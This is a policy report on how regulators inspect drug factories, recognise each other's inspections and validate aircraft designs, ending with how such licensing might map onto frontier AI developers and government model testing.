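A separate review of the producer adds safety when the regulator would otherwise learn about the factory too late or not at all. PreCheck is meant to prevent late discovery, since advice about a sterile filling room is most useful before construction starts. If a plant deals with the regulator only through its customers' applications, and a year passes without any, the regulator may hear nothing about a new manager or a shrinking quality department. The holder of an aircraft production certificate would have to report such changes.

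A filing can also go out of date. In 1996 the FDA let companies refer to information in an old establishment license but warned that it might stop allowing this as the information aged. A PreCheck master file could age in the same way if the company does not keep it current. Companies therefore need to be required to update a separate filing, and inspectors need to check it. Otherwise, reviewers may rely on an outdated description of the factory.

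A regulator cannot tell from a firm's good record which of its products are bad. Suppose that 5% of an excellent developer's medical apps do not work on patients, compared with 20% of an ordinary developer's. An accurate appraisal of the developers would find this useful difference, but it would give all of the excellent developer's apps the same grade. If that developer released 20 apps without any clinical review, the chance that at least one did not work would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The regulator would need evidence about each app to identify the ones that did not work.

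The FDA has suggested that a future program appraise each developer once, on matters that are the same for all its products, such as how it tests code and handles complaints. Reviewers could then spend their time on each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. A license for AI developers could save repeated work in the same way, but each model would still need its own tests.

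## Do factory inspections and enforcement make drugs better?

The evidence for inspections and enforcement is strongest on finding defects in factories and weakest on improving patients' health. FDA inspectors find real defects, although some inspectors find far more than others. Inspection results help somewhat in predicting later recalls, but the best study of this covers medical devices. For drugs, one study suggests that a bad inspection result makes a plant more reliable over the following year. Bad manufacturing probably harms some patients, but no one has tested whether enforcement makes patients healthier.

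### Why the question is hard

The obvious test would be to compare plants that the FDA inspects with plants that it leaves alone. The trouble is that the FDA picks plants for routine inspections partly because they look risky. According to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), FDA staff rank more than 4,000 plants with the help of a risk model and inspect as many as they have people for. (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits federal programs for Congress.)

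Suppose 100 risky plants would have 20 recalls a year without inspections, and 100 safer plants would have 5. The FDA inspects only the risky plants, which halves their recalls to 10. The inspected plants still have twice as many recalls as the others, so a simple comparison would make inspections look harmful.

Quality is also hard to measure. A patient whose blood pressure tablets are too weak may have a stroke years later without anyone suspecting the tablets. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as inspection results, recalls, shortages and reports of side effects. Each of these depends on something besides quality. Some inspectors are stricter than others, managers have some say over whether to recall a drug, a shortage can follow a jump in demand, and doctors do not report every side effect.

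### What inspectors find

Some inspections find clear problems. The Straits Times' *Black mould, bugs found at Chinese plants making GLP-1 compounding agents* describes FDA inspections of two plants that made ingredients for unapproved copies of weight-loss drugs. At one plant, inspectors found black mould on equipment. They also caught staff running from the laboratory with documents to stuff into lockers, and saw others pour product samples into sinks. At the other plant, workers had bought ingredients from other factories and put their own company's seal of approval on them.

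Inspectors sometimes find problems only after patients have been harmed. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, in which some patients lost their sight or died. GAO reports that inspectors later found the plant had not followed its procedures for preventing contamination. Because the inspectors already knew what to look for, the case does not show that a routine visit would have caught the problem.

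In fiscal year 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, 13% of FDA inspections received the worst of the agency's three grades, "official action indicated".

### How much the grade depends on the inspector

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011), in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, studied how much a plant's grade depends on who inspects it. In an earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, they analyzed 14,162 FDA inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. They estimated the chance of the worst grade, controlling for the kinds of drug each plant made, its previous grade and the reason for the visit. They also estimated a separate effect for each of 309 investigators with at least 35 inspections.

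About 18% of these investigators differed significantly from the average one. Within that group, an inspection raised the chance of the worst grade by 17 percentage points on average, and the strictest investigator raised it by 44 points.

Training and practice explained some of the differences. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilization were 26 points more likely to give the worst grade, but those who had taken a course on making active ingredients were 33 points less likely. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past 12 months was 20 points more likely to give the worst grade than one who had done five. Inspections from the year before that made no clear difference, which may mean that investigators lose the skill without practice.

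The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, which is too large to apply to a typical plant today. If only 13% of inspections end in the worst grade, a course cannot lower the chance of that grade by 33 percentage points.

The study's main weakness is that nobody knew the true condition of the plants, so when a strict investigator and a lenient one disagreed, either could have been wrong. The course on active ingredients might teach investigators to ignore harmless faults, or it might make them too sympathetic to manufacturers.

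More recent figures suggest that investigators still differ widely in how often they find problems. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reports on a congressional analysis of FDA inspections in India and China between 2014 and 2024, which covered investigators with at least ten inspections in either country. Some had found problems in all or nearly all of their inspections, while others had rarely found one. The analysis did not adjust for differences between the plants they visited, but Macher and colleagues found large gaps between investigators even after doing so.

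A regulator that can suspend a firm's license because of an inspection needs the result to depend mostly on the firm rather than the inspector. Staff turnover makes this harder. GAO found that the FDA hired 105 investigators into its general pool of about 230 positions between October 2021 and June 2024, and lost 105 over the same period. Many of the remaining investigators are relatively inexperienced.

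### Laboratory tests of finished drugs

Inspectors grade a plant's process, and a plant with a bad process can still make good tablets most of the time. Laboratory tests of drugs on the market could show how often a bad process leads to a bad drug.

The FDA does little of this testing. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reports that the agency tested 46 drugs in fiscal year 2025 and all but one passed every test. The pass rate is somewhat reassuring, because the FDA says that since 2018 it has chosen samples with known safety, effectiveness or quality concerns. But for 29 of the 46 drugs, it tested only one manufacturer's version. ProPublica also found that for years the agency did not regularly test drugs from factories that it eventually banned from the U.S. market.

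Even a random sample of 46 would be too small to settle much. The FDA would see one failure or none about 92% of the time if 1% of drugs were bad, and about 32% of the time if 5% were bad. Americans fill billions of generic prescriptions, so the difference between 1% and 5% would matter a lot to patients.

ProPublica hired a private laboratory to test several generic versions of three widely prescribed drugs. For two of the three, the laboratory found irregularities that experts said could make the drugs less effective. Three drugs are too few to represent the whole market. In 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more drugs, bought from pharmacies and wholesalers. It did not say how many it would test or what it would do about manufacturers whose drugs fail, beyond publishing the results.

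### Inspections without warning

The FDA has traditionally inspected American plants with little or no notice, but it has told plants in countries such as India and China weeks or months ahead, because investigators need to get visas and arrange travel. A plant can use that time to clean up.

In March 2022 the FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China. GAO explains that plants in the unannounced group get at most 72 hours' notice, while plants in the announced comparison group get at least eight weeks. The FDA planned about 250 inspections of each kind. By May 2024 it had started 94 unannounced and 20 announced inspections in India, and 16 unannounced and 12 announced in China.

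A working paper by Wright, Gray, Ball and Noh compares the grades Indian plants received when the FDA inspected them without warning in the trial with the grades the same plants had received earlier, after long notice. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, said that the odds of the worst grade were nearly 250% higher without warning. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 13% of the announced inspections had ended in the worst grade, odds 3.5 times as high would mean that about 34% of the unannounced ones did.

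Comparing each plant with itself removes permanent differences between plants, such as the drugs they make, but other things changed at the same time. GAO notes that the FDA sent two investigators to each unannounced inspection for safety reasons, whereas most inspections used to have one. Two people can find more problems than one person can. The plants may also have become worse during the pandemic, when the FDA almost stopped visiting India. A comparison with the announced inspections in the same trial would be fairer, though there were few of these by 2024.

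The FDA announced in May 2025 that it intended to expand unannounced inspections abroad. It had told GAO that the trial's final evaluation would take several years, so it decided before it had the full results. The decision is defensible, since the main drawback of inspecting without notice is the time and money the FDA itself spends, and American plants are already inspected this way.

Studies disagree about whether foreign plants do worse than American ones. In the years Macher and colleagues studied, American plants were more likely to get the worst grade, perhaps because foreign plants had time to prepare. EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge* describes a newer study of inspections from 2014 to 2024, in which inspectors found objectionable conditions in 61.9% of foreign inspections and 49.3% of American ones. That study also counts milder faults.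 It uses more than 177,000 inspection outcomes, but at about 1,700 drug inspections a year the FDA would have done far fewer, so the data probably include other products or count some inspections more than once. The lead author runs a company that sells regulatory information.

### Do results predict later quality?

The best study of whether inspections predict recalls is about medical devices, which the FDA inspects under different rules from drugs. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) followed plants over seven years. The sample covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to DOTmed (2017). The study modeled the recall hazard, the rate at which plants have recalls at a given time, and allowed for plants with several recalls.

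Inspection outcomes predicted later recalls, but the prediction became unreliable as investigators returned to plants they had already inspected. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the recall hazard was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection result.

One explanation is that investigators who know a plant become too trusting or keep checking the same things. Another is that the FDA sends the same person back to plants with more problems, which would have more recalls anyway. The researchers recommend rotating investigators, which they estimate would prevent about 100 device recalls a year. That estimate assumes familiarity is the cause.

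Macher and colleagues found that investigators who had recently inspected many plants gave more bad grades, while the device study suggests that investigators who return to the same plant notice less. A regulator could therefore have its investigators inspect often and send them to different plants.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of an inspection's predictive power, because an inspection can prompt a recall. Macher and colleagues note that companies often respond to the worst grade by recalling products. The bad grade then comes before the recall even if the plant's quality has started to improve, which may account for some of the predictive power in the device study.

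Macher and colleagues found that drug plants given the worst grade at one inspection were much more likely to receive it at the next. But the next investigator can read the previous report, so the two grades are not independent.

### Do plants improve after an inspection?

In 2016 GAO reported that plants with the worst inspection grade were more likely to have shortages soon afterwards. One interpretation was that the repairs the FDA demanded took time away from making drugs. If so, inspectors might hesitate to give bad grades.

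Wang, Ball, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, found the opposite. They pointed out that a badly run plant is more likely both to fail an inspection and to run out of drugs, so failed inspections and shortages can go together even if the inspection does not cause the shortage. To separate the effect of the inspection from that of bad management, they used an instrumental variable, which affects a plant's grade but has no other connection to shortages. For example, if the FDA assigned investigators at random, an investigator's strictness could serve as an instrument, because strict investigators would visit good and bad plants equally often.

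Gies Business' *Unfavorable FDA inspection outcomes associated with fewer future drug shortages* (2025) reports a study that combined about 20 years of FDA inspection data with drug shortage records. Plants with the middle grade were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage in the next 12 months, and plants with the worst grade were 96.4% less likely.

The second figure is hard to take literally. It implies that the worst grade would cut a plant's chance of a shortage from 10% to less than 0.4% within a year, a remarkable result for any program of repairs. The result also depends on the instrument affecting shortages only through the grade, which no data can fully confirm. Still, more severe grades went with larger reductions, as one would expect if plants fix their problems when the FDA insists.

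The researchers think plants typically improve their processes after a bad inspection. This is plausible, but they infer it from data on drug shortages, and a plant might produce more steadily without making better tablets.

If inspections keep plants careful, plants should get worse the longer they go without one. Macher and colleagues found that the chance of the worst grade rose with the time since the last inspection. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when they compared each plant with itself over time. The plants that the FDA visited less often may simply have been worse.

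The pandemic might have provided a better test. The FDA paused most inspections in March 2020, and the number in India fell sharply:

| Fiscal year | Inspections in India | Inspections in China | All inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 305 | 167 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 155 | 30 | 750 |
| 2021 | 9 | 25 | 365 |
| 2022 | 83 | 17 | 763 |
| 2023 | 212 | 90 | 1,065 |

The share of inspections with the worst grade rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021, according to GAO. This doesn't necessarily mean that factories got worse, because in 2021 the FDA mainly visited plants it already had reason to suspect. By 2023, when routine inspections had resumed, the share was close to its pre-pandemic level.

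This suggests that standards at most plants did not collapse without inspectors. But foreign plants still usually had weeks to prepare, so a careless plant could have made itself look better before the visit. The gap in inspections also remains. At the 2023 pace, the FDA would need about four and a half years to visit each of the 4,743 plants on its list once, and longer if it revisited some.

### Do patients benefit?

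*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), by Noh, Gray, Ball and colleagues, is the most relevant study of patients and compares generic drugs by where companies make them. It matched drugs with the same active ingredient, form and route of administration. According to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, the sample was 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 from advanced economies. The FDA does not publish which plant makes which drug, so the researchers worked it out from drug labels.

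They then counted reports of serious side effects in the FDA's adverse event database. Ball told senators that generics from India had over 50% more reports than equivalent generics from the United States, and that the difference came particularly from older generics, which earn less profit. This fits the idea that manufacturers cut costs as prices fall.

The IPA, an Indian drug industry group, disputed the conclusion. According to ThePrint, it said that the database suffers from reporting biases, doesn't record how many people took each drug, and cannot establish cause. The missing number of patients is the most serious of these problems. Suppose 100,000 people take an American version of a drug, 150,000 take an Indian version, and one person in 10,000 has a serious side effect with either. The database would contain 10 reports for the American version and 15 for the Indian one, or 50% more,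 although the two are equally safe. To rule this out, researchers need sales figures from another source.

Ball replies that the imperfections in the data should be random, and that random errors would make a real difference harder to detect. That is true of mistakes such as misspelled drug names, which should affect both countries equally. The argument does not apply to sales volumes, because companies in one country may sell more of the older, cheaper drugs.

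The study is evidence that manufacturing affects patients, but it does not test enforcement. The FDA inspected plants in both countries, so any real difference in quality persisted despite its inspections, and the comparison cannot show whether the difference would have been larger without them. Ball also reports that drugs from Indian plants with announced inspections had more serious side effects than drugs from similar American plants with unannounced ones. But the plants were also in different countries, so this comparison cannot show that surprise inspections protect patients.

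No study has tested whether patients who take a plant's drugs have fewer problems after the FDA forces the plant to improve. Ball co-wrote the studies on side effects, shortages, unannounced inspections and device recalls, so researchers who do not work with him also need to confirm much of the recent evidence.

### Enforcement and shortages

Even if enforcement makes drugs better, it can cause shortages. An FDA task force cited by Gies Business attributed 62% of drug shortages from 2013 to 2017 to quality problems. Managing shortages costs American hospitals more than $600 million a year, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Recommendation 3 Enhance Supply Chain Oversight* (2025). Patients may also have to wait for treatment or switch drugs.

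Cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that contains platinum, is the best-known recent case. Events unfolded like this:

1. FDA inspectors found quality problems at one company's plant. They had serious concerns about the integrity of its data.
2. The company shut down production.
3. The FDA listed cisplatin as in shortage in February 2023.
4. Demand moved to carboplatin, a related drug, and its manufacturers could not make enough.
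5. The FDA listed carboplatin as in shortage in April 2023.

The FDA cited estimates that up to 500,000 Americans could have a cancer whose treatment relies on a platinum drug, though presumably far fewer went without one.

The FDA's inspection started this chain of events, but the company decided to stop. Citeline's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage* reports that Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug center, criticized the company for suspending operations without contacting the agency first. The FDA can sometimes soften enforcement when a drug is scarce, as it did when it left Ranbaxy's ganciclovir out of an import alert, but it needs advance warning to do so.

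Without the inspection, patients would have kept getting cisplatin, but from a plant whose data the FDA had reason to doubt. Because the plant's records were unreliable, it is hard to know how much of its cisplatin was bad, and therefore whether the inspection prevented more harm than the shortage caused.

The case is compatible with the finding that bad grades reduce shortages, though the two seem to conflict. An instrumental-variable estimate mostly reflects the effect on borderline plants, which would have received a different grade after a slightly different inspection. These plants can usually fix their problems while they keep operating. A plant with serious data problems would fail under almost any inspector and may have to stop production. An average over many plants can also hide a rare disaster at a plant that supplies much of the market.

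More inspections might have prevented some shortages by finding problems while they were still small. Tinglong Dai, a Johns Hopkins University professor quoted in Inside Health Policy, blames the FDA's lax inspections of foreign plants for contributing to shortages. His view is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, though neither shows how many more inspections the FDA would need.

Enforcement can also do less visible harm by discouraging improvement. According to Macher and colleagues, plants that the FDA inspected because of a new or changed process were much more likely to get the worst grade than plants on routine visits. A manager who leaves an old process alone can argue that the last investigator accepted it, while changing it is risky if the next investigator might be much stricter. Macher and Nickerson estimated in 2006 that drug companies could save $50 billion a year or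 more in manufacturing costs if they were less cautious, but inconsistent inspectors are only one reason for that caution.

### Why buyers do not pay for quality

In most markets, a company can charge more for a better product. But a pharmacist buying generic tablets cannot easily tell a carefully made batch from a careless one, and the FDA says approved generics are equivalent, so buyers choose mainly on price. Ball argues that this produces a race to the bottom, in which manufacturers look for the cheapest staff, equipment and ingredients. Inspections then have to provide the incentive for quality that the market does not.

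Ball wants drug labels to show the country of manufacture and a quality rating of up to five stars. He and his colleagues tested the idea in an experiment with thousands of consumers and pharmacists. When the labels showed only the country, people strongly preferred American drugs to Chinese and Indian ones. When the labels also showed quality, people preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. The experiment shows that people would use the information if they had it. But it had not been peer reviewed when Ball described it, and choosing a label in an experiment is easier than persuading a pharmacy to stock a different tablet.

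Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026) agrees that price competition squeezes out investment in quality, but argues that information aimed at consumers doesn't match how the generic market works and could backfire. It favors changing the incentives of the organizations that buy drugs, so that reliable manufacturing is profitable. Ishitani's dissertation on the generic drug market, *In Defense of the Middleman*, also points to these buyers. Consumers implicitly rely on wholesalers and retailers to choose good drugs, but those companies may have reasons to choose worse ones.

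Whether a quality label helps patients depends on who buys the drug. Patients get cisplatin by infusion at a hospital or clinic, so they don't choose between versions at a pharmacy. A star on the label would have done little for them unless the hospital was willing to pay more for the starred version.

A rating would also be only as reliable as the inspections behind it. Ball suggests using the FDA's existing risk scores for plants. If those scores depend on inspection grades, a plant could lose a star because the FDA sent a stricter investigator.

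## When does one country accept another's inspections and certificates?

A German plant that makes tablets for both Europe and the United States has to satisfy two regulators. If German inspectors visit in March, an FDA visit in June will mostly repeat their work. The FDA cannot visit every drug plant on its list in a year, so regulators have good reason to use each other's inspections.

Regulators accept each other's findings about a site more readily than each other's judgments about a product. Mold in a drug factory's filling room matters in any country. But approving a drug also means deciding how much risk patients should accept for a given benefit, and the FDA does not leave that decision to European regulators. Aviation regulators do rely on each other's judgments of a design, though they normally review some of it themselves first.

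### The US–EU agreement on drug factories

The United States and the European Union signed an agreement in 1998 to let each rely on the other's GMP inspections, but they never fully implemented it. In 2017 they replaced its section on medicines with a new annex, which took effect for human medicines that November.

Under the annex, each side accepts the other's inspection documents for plants in the other's territory. The text published by the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) defines accepting a document as relying on its "factual findings". The FDA therefore uses what a French inspector saw but draws its own conclusion about the plant. The two sides can also respond differently to the same facts. In the EU, a statement of non-compliance means the plant's products can no longer be sold, while an FDA warning letter does not by itself take drugs off the market.

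Before relying on each other's inspections, the EU and the United States assessed each other's inspectorates. The EU had only the FDA to assess. It audited the agency, compared EU and US legal requirements, and finished in mid-2017.

The FDA had to assess the inspectorates of all 28 countries that were then in the EU. EU law sets the main rules, but each country has some discretion in applying them, as the agency explains in the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023). The EU already audited its members' inspectorates, and from 2014 FDA staff went along to watch. The auditors checked 78 indicators and observed inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA then reviewed each inspectorate separately, using:

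- the audit report and evidence that the inspectorate had fixed any problems
- four of its inspection reports
- training records for the inspectors who wrote them
- its rules on conflicts of interest
- a list of the plants it oversees

The FDA had 70 days to assess each country after receiving a complete set of translated documents, and its two teams could assess only two countries at a time. It recognized the first eight inspectorates on November 1, 2017, the minimum the annex required for reliance to begin on that date. Germany, where the FDA had inspected more plants than in any other EU country, was not recognized until June 2019.

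The annex would have ended on July 15, 2019, if the FDA had not finished assessing every country that had submitted its documents on schedule. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA recognized the last inspectorate, Slovakia's, on July 11. The assessments had taken about five years, and 21 years had passed since the first signature.

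The FDA sometimes recognized only part of an inspectorate's work. An archived version of its *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* page shows that its recognition of Malta excluded sterile drugs, biologics and some highly potent drugs. For Slovakia, it covered only synthetic active ingredients for drugs taken by mouth, made in plants dedicated to a single product. Limiting recognition in this way is more sensible than a single pass or fail for each country, because an inspector who is competent to judge a tablet plant may have little experience of sterile filling.

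### What the agreement covers

| Status in June 2026 | Products |
|---|---|
| Covered | Most marketed human medicines, their active ingredients, biotechnology medicines, allergy products and most veterinary drugs |
| Not covered, though the two sides may add them | Human vaccines, medicines made from plasma and medicines still in trials |
| Not currently covered | Advanced therapies, such as gene and cell therapies |
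| Excluded | Human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and veterinary immunological products |

The two sides were due to consider adding vaccines and plasma medicines by July 2022, but had not added them as of June 2026. They added veterinary drugs in May 2023, and the FDA took another three years to finish assessing the authorities responsible for them, which in many countries are separate from those for human medicines.

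The duty to accept inspection documents applies only to plants in the inspectorate's own territory. Relying on an inspection elsewhere, such as a Spanish inspection of a plant in India, is optional. Since October 2025, EU countries have been able to use FDA inspections outside the United States, case by case, to postpone their own inspections. The FDA has also begun to use European inspections in other countries, but its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists no recognized inspections in India or China for fiscal year 2025. Many of the drugs that Americans and Europeans take come from those two countries, so wider reliance there could avoid many duplicate inspections.

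Drug approvals remain separate, so a company that wants to sell in both markets must apply to both regulators, and either can refuse a drug that the other has approved. Preapproval inspections are also partly separate, because a European report on a plant's general condition cannot show whether the plant can make a particular drug. The two sides agreed in December 2019 to plan how they could rely on each other's preapproval inspections, but the trade article *Despite MRA* reports that a European working group had put the work on hold by 2021.

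The FDA can nevertheless use a partner's routine inspection to decide whether it needs a preapproval inspection. It did this with 69 partner inspections in fiscal year 2025, the most so far, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. A plant's general condition often decides what happens to an application. Of the nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that needed a factory check, the same report found that the FDA had refused 28% as submitted, and a factory problem had held up approval in 43% of those refusals. In more than half of the cases with a factory problem, the plant already had a bad or provisional rating before the company applied. A European inspection can therefore influence an American decision about a drug, although the FDA does not accept European approvals.

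The agreement also ended some repeat testing of imported medicines. Companies importing medicines into the EU normally have to test each batch again on arrival. Since July 2019, the EU's Qualified Persons, who certify batches before sale, have not had to repeat these tests on human medicines made and tested in the United States, as long as each batch comes with the manufacturer's certificate. This part of the annex could not begin until the FDA had recognized every EU inspectorate, so countries that were already approved had a reason to want the others approved too.

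### How many inspections it has avoided

Early figures were encouraging. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), written by an FDA official, reports that the agency had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing its partners' information. The EU had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA 14 for the EU. The trade article *MRA* quotes the FDA's report for 2019, which said that relying on partners' reports had cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25%.

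Later figures are harder to interpret. *Despite MRA* gives 144 partner inspections covered by mutual recognition in 2022 and 187 in 2023. For fiscal year 2025, the FDA's quality report counts 61, while its annual report to Congress counts 392 routine inspections, 368 in the EU and 24 in the United Kingdom. The report to Congress includes animal drugs and some biologics that the quality report leaves out, but neither report explains the difference. A recognized inspection also does not necessarily replace an FDA inspection, because the FDA might not have planned to visit that plant that year.

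The trade article *More FDA Inspections again* reports that FDA inspections of plants in the EU rose again in 2023, and that the agreement would have covered about three quarters of them. The agreement was meant to make such visits unnecessary, but it allows them after a complaint or a worrying report, which may explain some of them. If these exceptions don't account for the rise, it suggests that the agreement was saving less work than the early figures implied.

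The FDA says it uses the staff time it saves to inspect riskier plants elsewhere, which is the main way the agreement could help patients. The agency's quality report lists 207 inspections in India, 163 in China and 103 in Europe for fiscal year 2025, and partners carried out some of the European ones. These figures are consistent with the claim, but they cannot show where the FDA would have sent its investigators without the agreement.

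No one has shown that the agreement made medicines safer. At the FDA's request, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine studied such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on their successes and problems. Abdoo agreed that the FDA needed more than counts of inspections. A useful study would compare recalls from European plants before and after the FDA began relying on local inspectors, with plants in countries that have no agreement as a control.

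### Cooperation without an obligation

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) brings together more than 50 regulatory authorities, including the FDA. It combines the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, a 1970 treaty under which countries recognize each other's inspections, with the Scheme, a non-binding arrangement that dates from 1995. PIC/S adopted a new version of the Scheme in November 2026, which is also non-binding (PIC/S, *Revision of the PIC Scheme*, 2026).

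Members of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Cooperation Scheme work toward common standards for good manufacturing practice, train inspectors in similar ways and help inspectorates build their own quality systems. They have no duty to accept each other's reports or even to exchange information, as Healthcare Packaging's *Pharmaceutical Inspection Cooperation Scheme Seeks Global Harmonization* explains. A regulator can join without giving up any control, which probably helps explain why so many have.

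Some reliance happens under the Scheme anyway. PIC/S (2018) published guidance on using another authority's work, instead of a visit, to confirm that a foreign plant complies. The Scheme also made the US–EU agreement easier to carry out. The 78 indicators used to audit European inspectorates came from PIC/S's own assessment program, so the FDA could judge those inspectorates by a method it already knew as a member.

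IFPMA's *Advancing GMP inspection reliance from pilots to practice* (2026), a position paper from an international drug industry group, orders these approaches from informal pilot projects to mutual recognition agreements, which make reliance a legal duty. Drug companies benefit from fewer inspections, so they have an interest in more formal arrangements. But the mutual recognition agreement with the EU took five years of assessments, and a regulator with few staff may get more from reading a report by another regulator it trusts.

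### Recognizing an aircraft and validating its design

Airliners cross borders every day, so aviation needed a rule that did not require each pair of countries to assess each other first. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, countries must recognize an airworthiness certificate issued by the country where the aircraft is registered, provided that country's requirements meet or exceed the minimum standards set under the convention. A Brazilian airliner can therefore land in Lisbon without a Portuguese airworthiness certificate.

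This duty does not oblige Portugal to let its own airlines buy the same model. A regulator first needs to approve the design, and the international minimum standards are much less detailed than the American or European rules for airliners. Countries with aircraft industries therefore make bilateral agreements on how far each will rely on the other's findings about designs, factories and individual aircraft.

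The regulator in the designer's country does the full certification and issues the original type certificate. The foreign regulator then reviews part of that work and issues its own certificate, a process called validation. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, the foreign regulator concentrates on areas such as new technology and differences between the two sets of rules. It accepts many smaller design changes with little or no technical review. Validation saves the company from repeating every test, but the foreign regulator may miss a mistake in a part it did not review.

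### How the 737 MAX broke that trust

Foreign regulators had relied largely on the FAA's work when they approved the 737 MAX. After the second crash, on March 10, 2019, several grounded the airplane before the FAA did. China did so the next day. EASA suspended MAX flights in Europe on March 12, while the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the airplane. Canada followed on March 13, hours before the FAA.

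The Chicago Convention did not prevent this. A country controls what its own airlines fly, and the treaty also lets it close its airspace temporarily for public safety if it treats aircraft of all nationalities alike. These countries judged that two similar crashes within five months were enough reason to stop flights while investigators determined whether the FAA's original approval was wrong.

The FAA then invited foreign regulators, including those of China, Canada, Brazil and the EU, to join a review of how it had certified the flight controls. The reviewers reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not adequately understood the software at fault.

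EASA insisted on approving Boeing's corrections to the 737 MAX itself and reviewing the design independently, and its pilots flew their own tests. The FAA cleared the MAX to return in November 2020, but EASA and Canada waited until January 2021. For about two months, American airlines could fly the MAX within the United States but not to Europe. EASA and Canada also let pilots silence a false stall warning by cutting its power, a step the FAA had not included in its procedures. EASA temporarily banned the MAX from flying one kind of precision landing approach. China approved the MAX in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

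The foreign regulators kept their agreements with the FAA, and EASA still validates American designs instead of certifying them from scratch. But it said it would examine American projects more closely. This is a reasonable change, though it slows approval for manufacturers. The level of scrutiny now depends more on how critical a system is and less on the reputation of the agency that first approved it.

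### Certification as trade pressure

Recognition can also break down for reasons unrelated to safety. On January 29, 2026, President Trump wrote on social media that the United States was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express business jets and all other aircraft made in Canada. He said this would last until Canada certified several jets made by Gulfstream, an American competitor, and threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft.

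The threat included no claim of a fault in any Canadian airplane. Canada's delay in validating a Gulfstream is not evidence that a Bombardier is unsafe, so the FAA could not use it to make the safety finding it needs to revoke a certificate. Carrying out the threat against aircraft already in service would also have hurt American airlines, which fly many Canadian-built jets.

Trump's complaint could still have had some merit. A regulator can protect a domestic manufacturer by asking endless questions when it validates a foreign rival's airplane, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from caution. A deadline for validation, or a joint technical panel to hear complaints, would address that problem directly. Using unrelated certificates as pressure gives a regulator a reason to approve an airplane before it has finished checking it, and other countries then have less reason to trust its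 approval.

### The conditions that made recognition work

The drug agreement and the aviation agreements differ in what they accept, but they share four conditions:

1. Common standards. The two sides need comparable rules, though not identical procedures. The FDA recognizes European inspectorates that organize their visits differently from its own.
2. Assessed inspectors. Assessment has to continue after recognition. Each EU inspectorate must undergo an audit every five or six years, which the FDA may observe. If six years pass without one, the FDA can audit the inspectorate itself.
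3. Shared reports. A recognized inspectorate must send a requested report on a marketed drug's plant within 30 days. Factory reports contain trade secrets, and the FDA needed a 2012 law before it could share some of them without the company's consent. It first has to certify that the foreign government can protect them.
4. A right to reinspect. Either side may inspect a plant in the other's territory after giving written notice, and the local inspectorate may join the visit. Either may also suspend its recognition of one inspectorate and keep the rest of the agreement.

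The Boeing 737 MAX case shows why the right to reinspect matters even between regulators that trust each other. EASA could rely on the FAA for most things because it could still do its own review when the FAA made a serious mistake. A country that had given up that right would have had to either accept the FAA's judgment or leave the agreement.

### What governments do with AI tests and audits

Governments have begun to test AI models together. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results. In November 2024 institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a trial in which several countries tested the same Meta model, partly to learn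 how differences in method affect the results.

These exercises concern a product, so they are more like a shared test flight than a shared factory inspection. The two institutes had no power to approve or block the models, and neither government agreed to accept the other's findings in place of its own. The Singapore trial deals with common standards, because two governments cannot rely on each other's results if their tests measure different things.

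No country appears to have agreed to accept another's audits of frontier AI developers. The closest provision is Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, which lets assessment bodies in a foreign country do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with that country. It applies to bodies that check high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification, not to audits of companies that develop general-purpose models. An agreement under Article 39 would resemble the drug agreement more than the joint model tests do, because the EU would accept a foreign assessor's work in general, not just the result of one test.

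## What would the product, the producer and the operator be in frontier AI?

Any government that wants to license AI developers first has to decide what each license would cover. Aviation has four certificates, and each has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Aviation certificate | What it covers | Nearest counterpart in AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | Approval of a model, its safeguards and its conditions of use | Fairly good, but a model is easier to change |
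| Production certificate | The factory's ability to repeat the design | Almost nothing, since computers copy models exactly | Poor |
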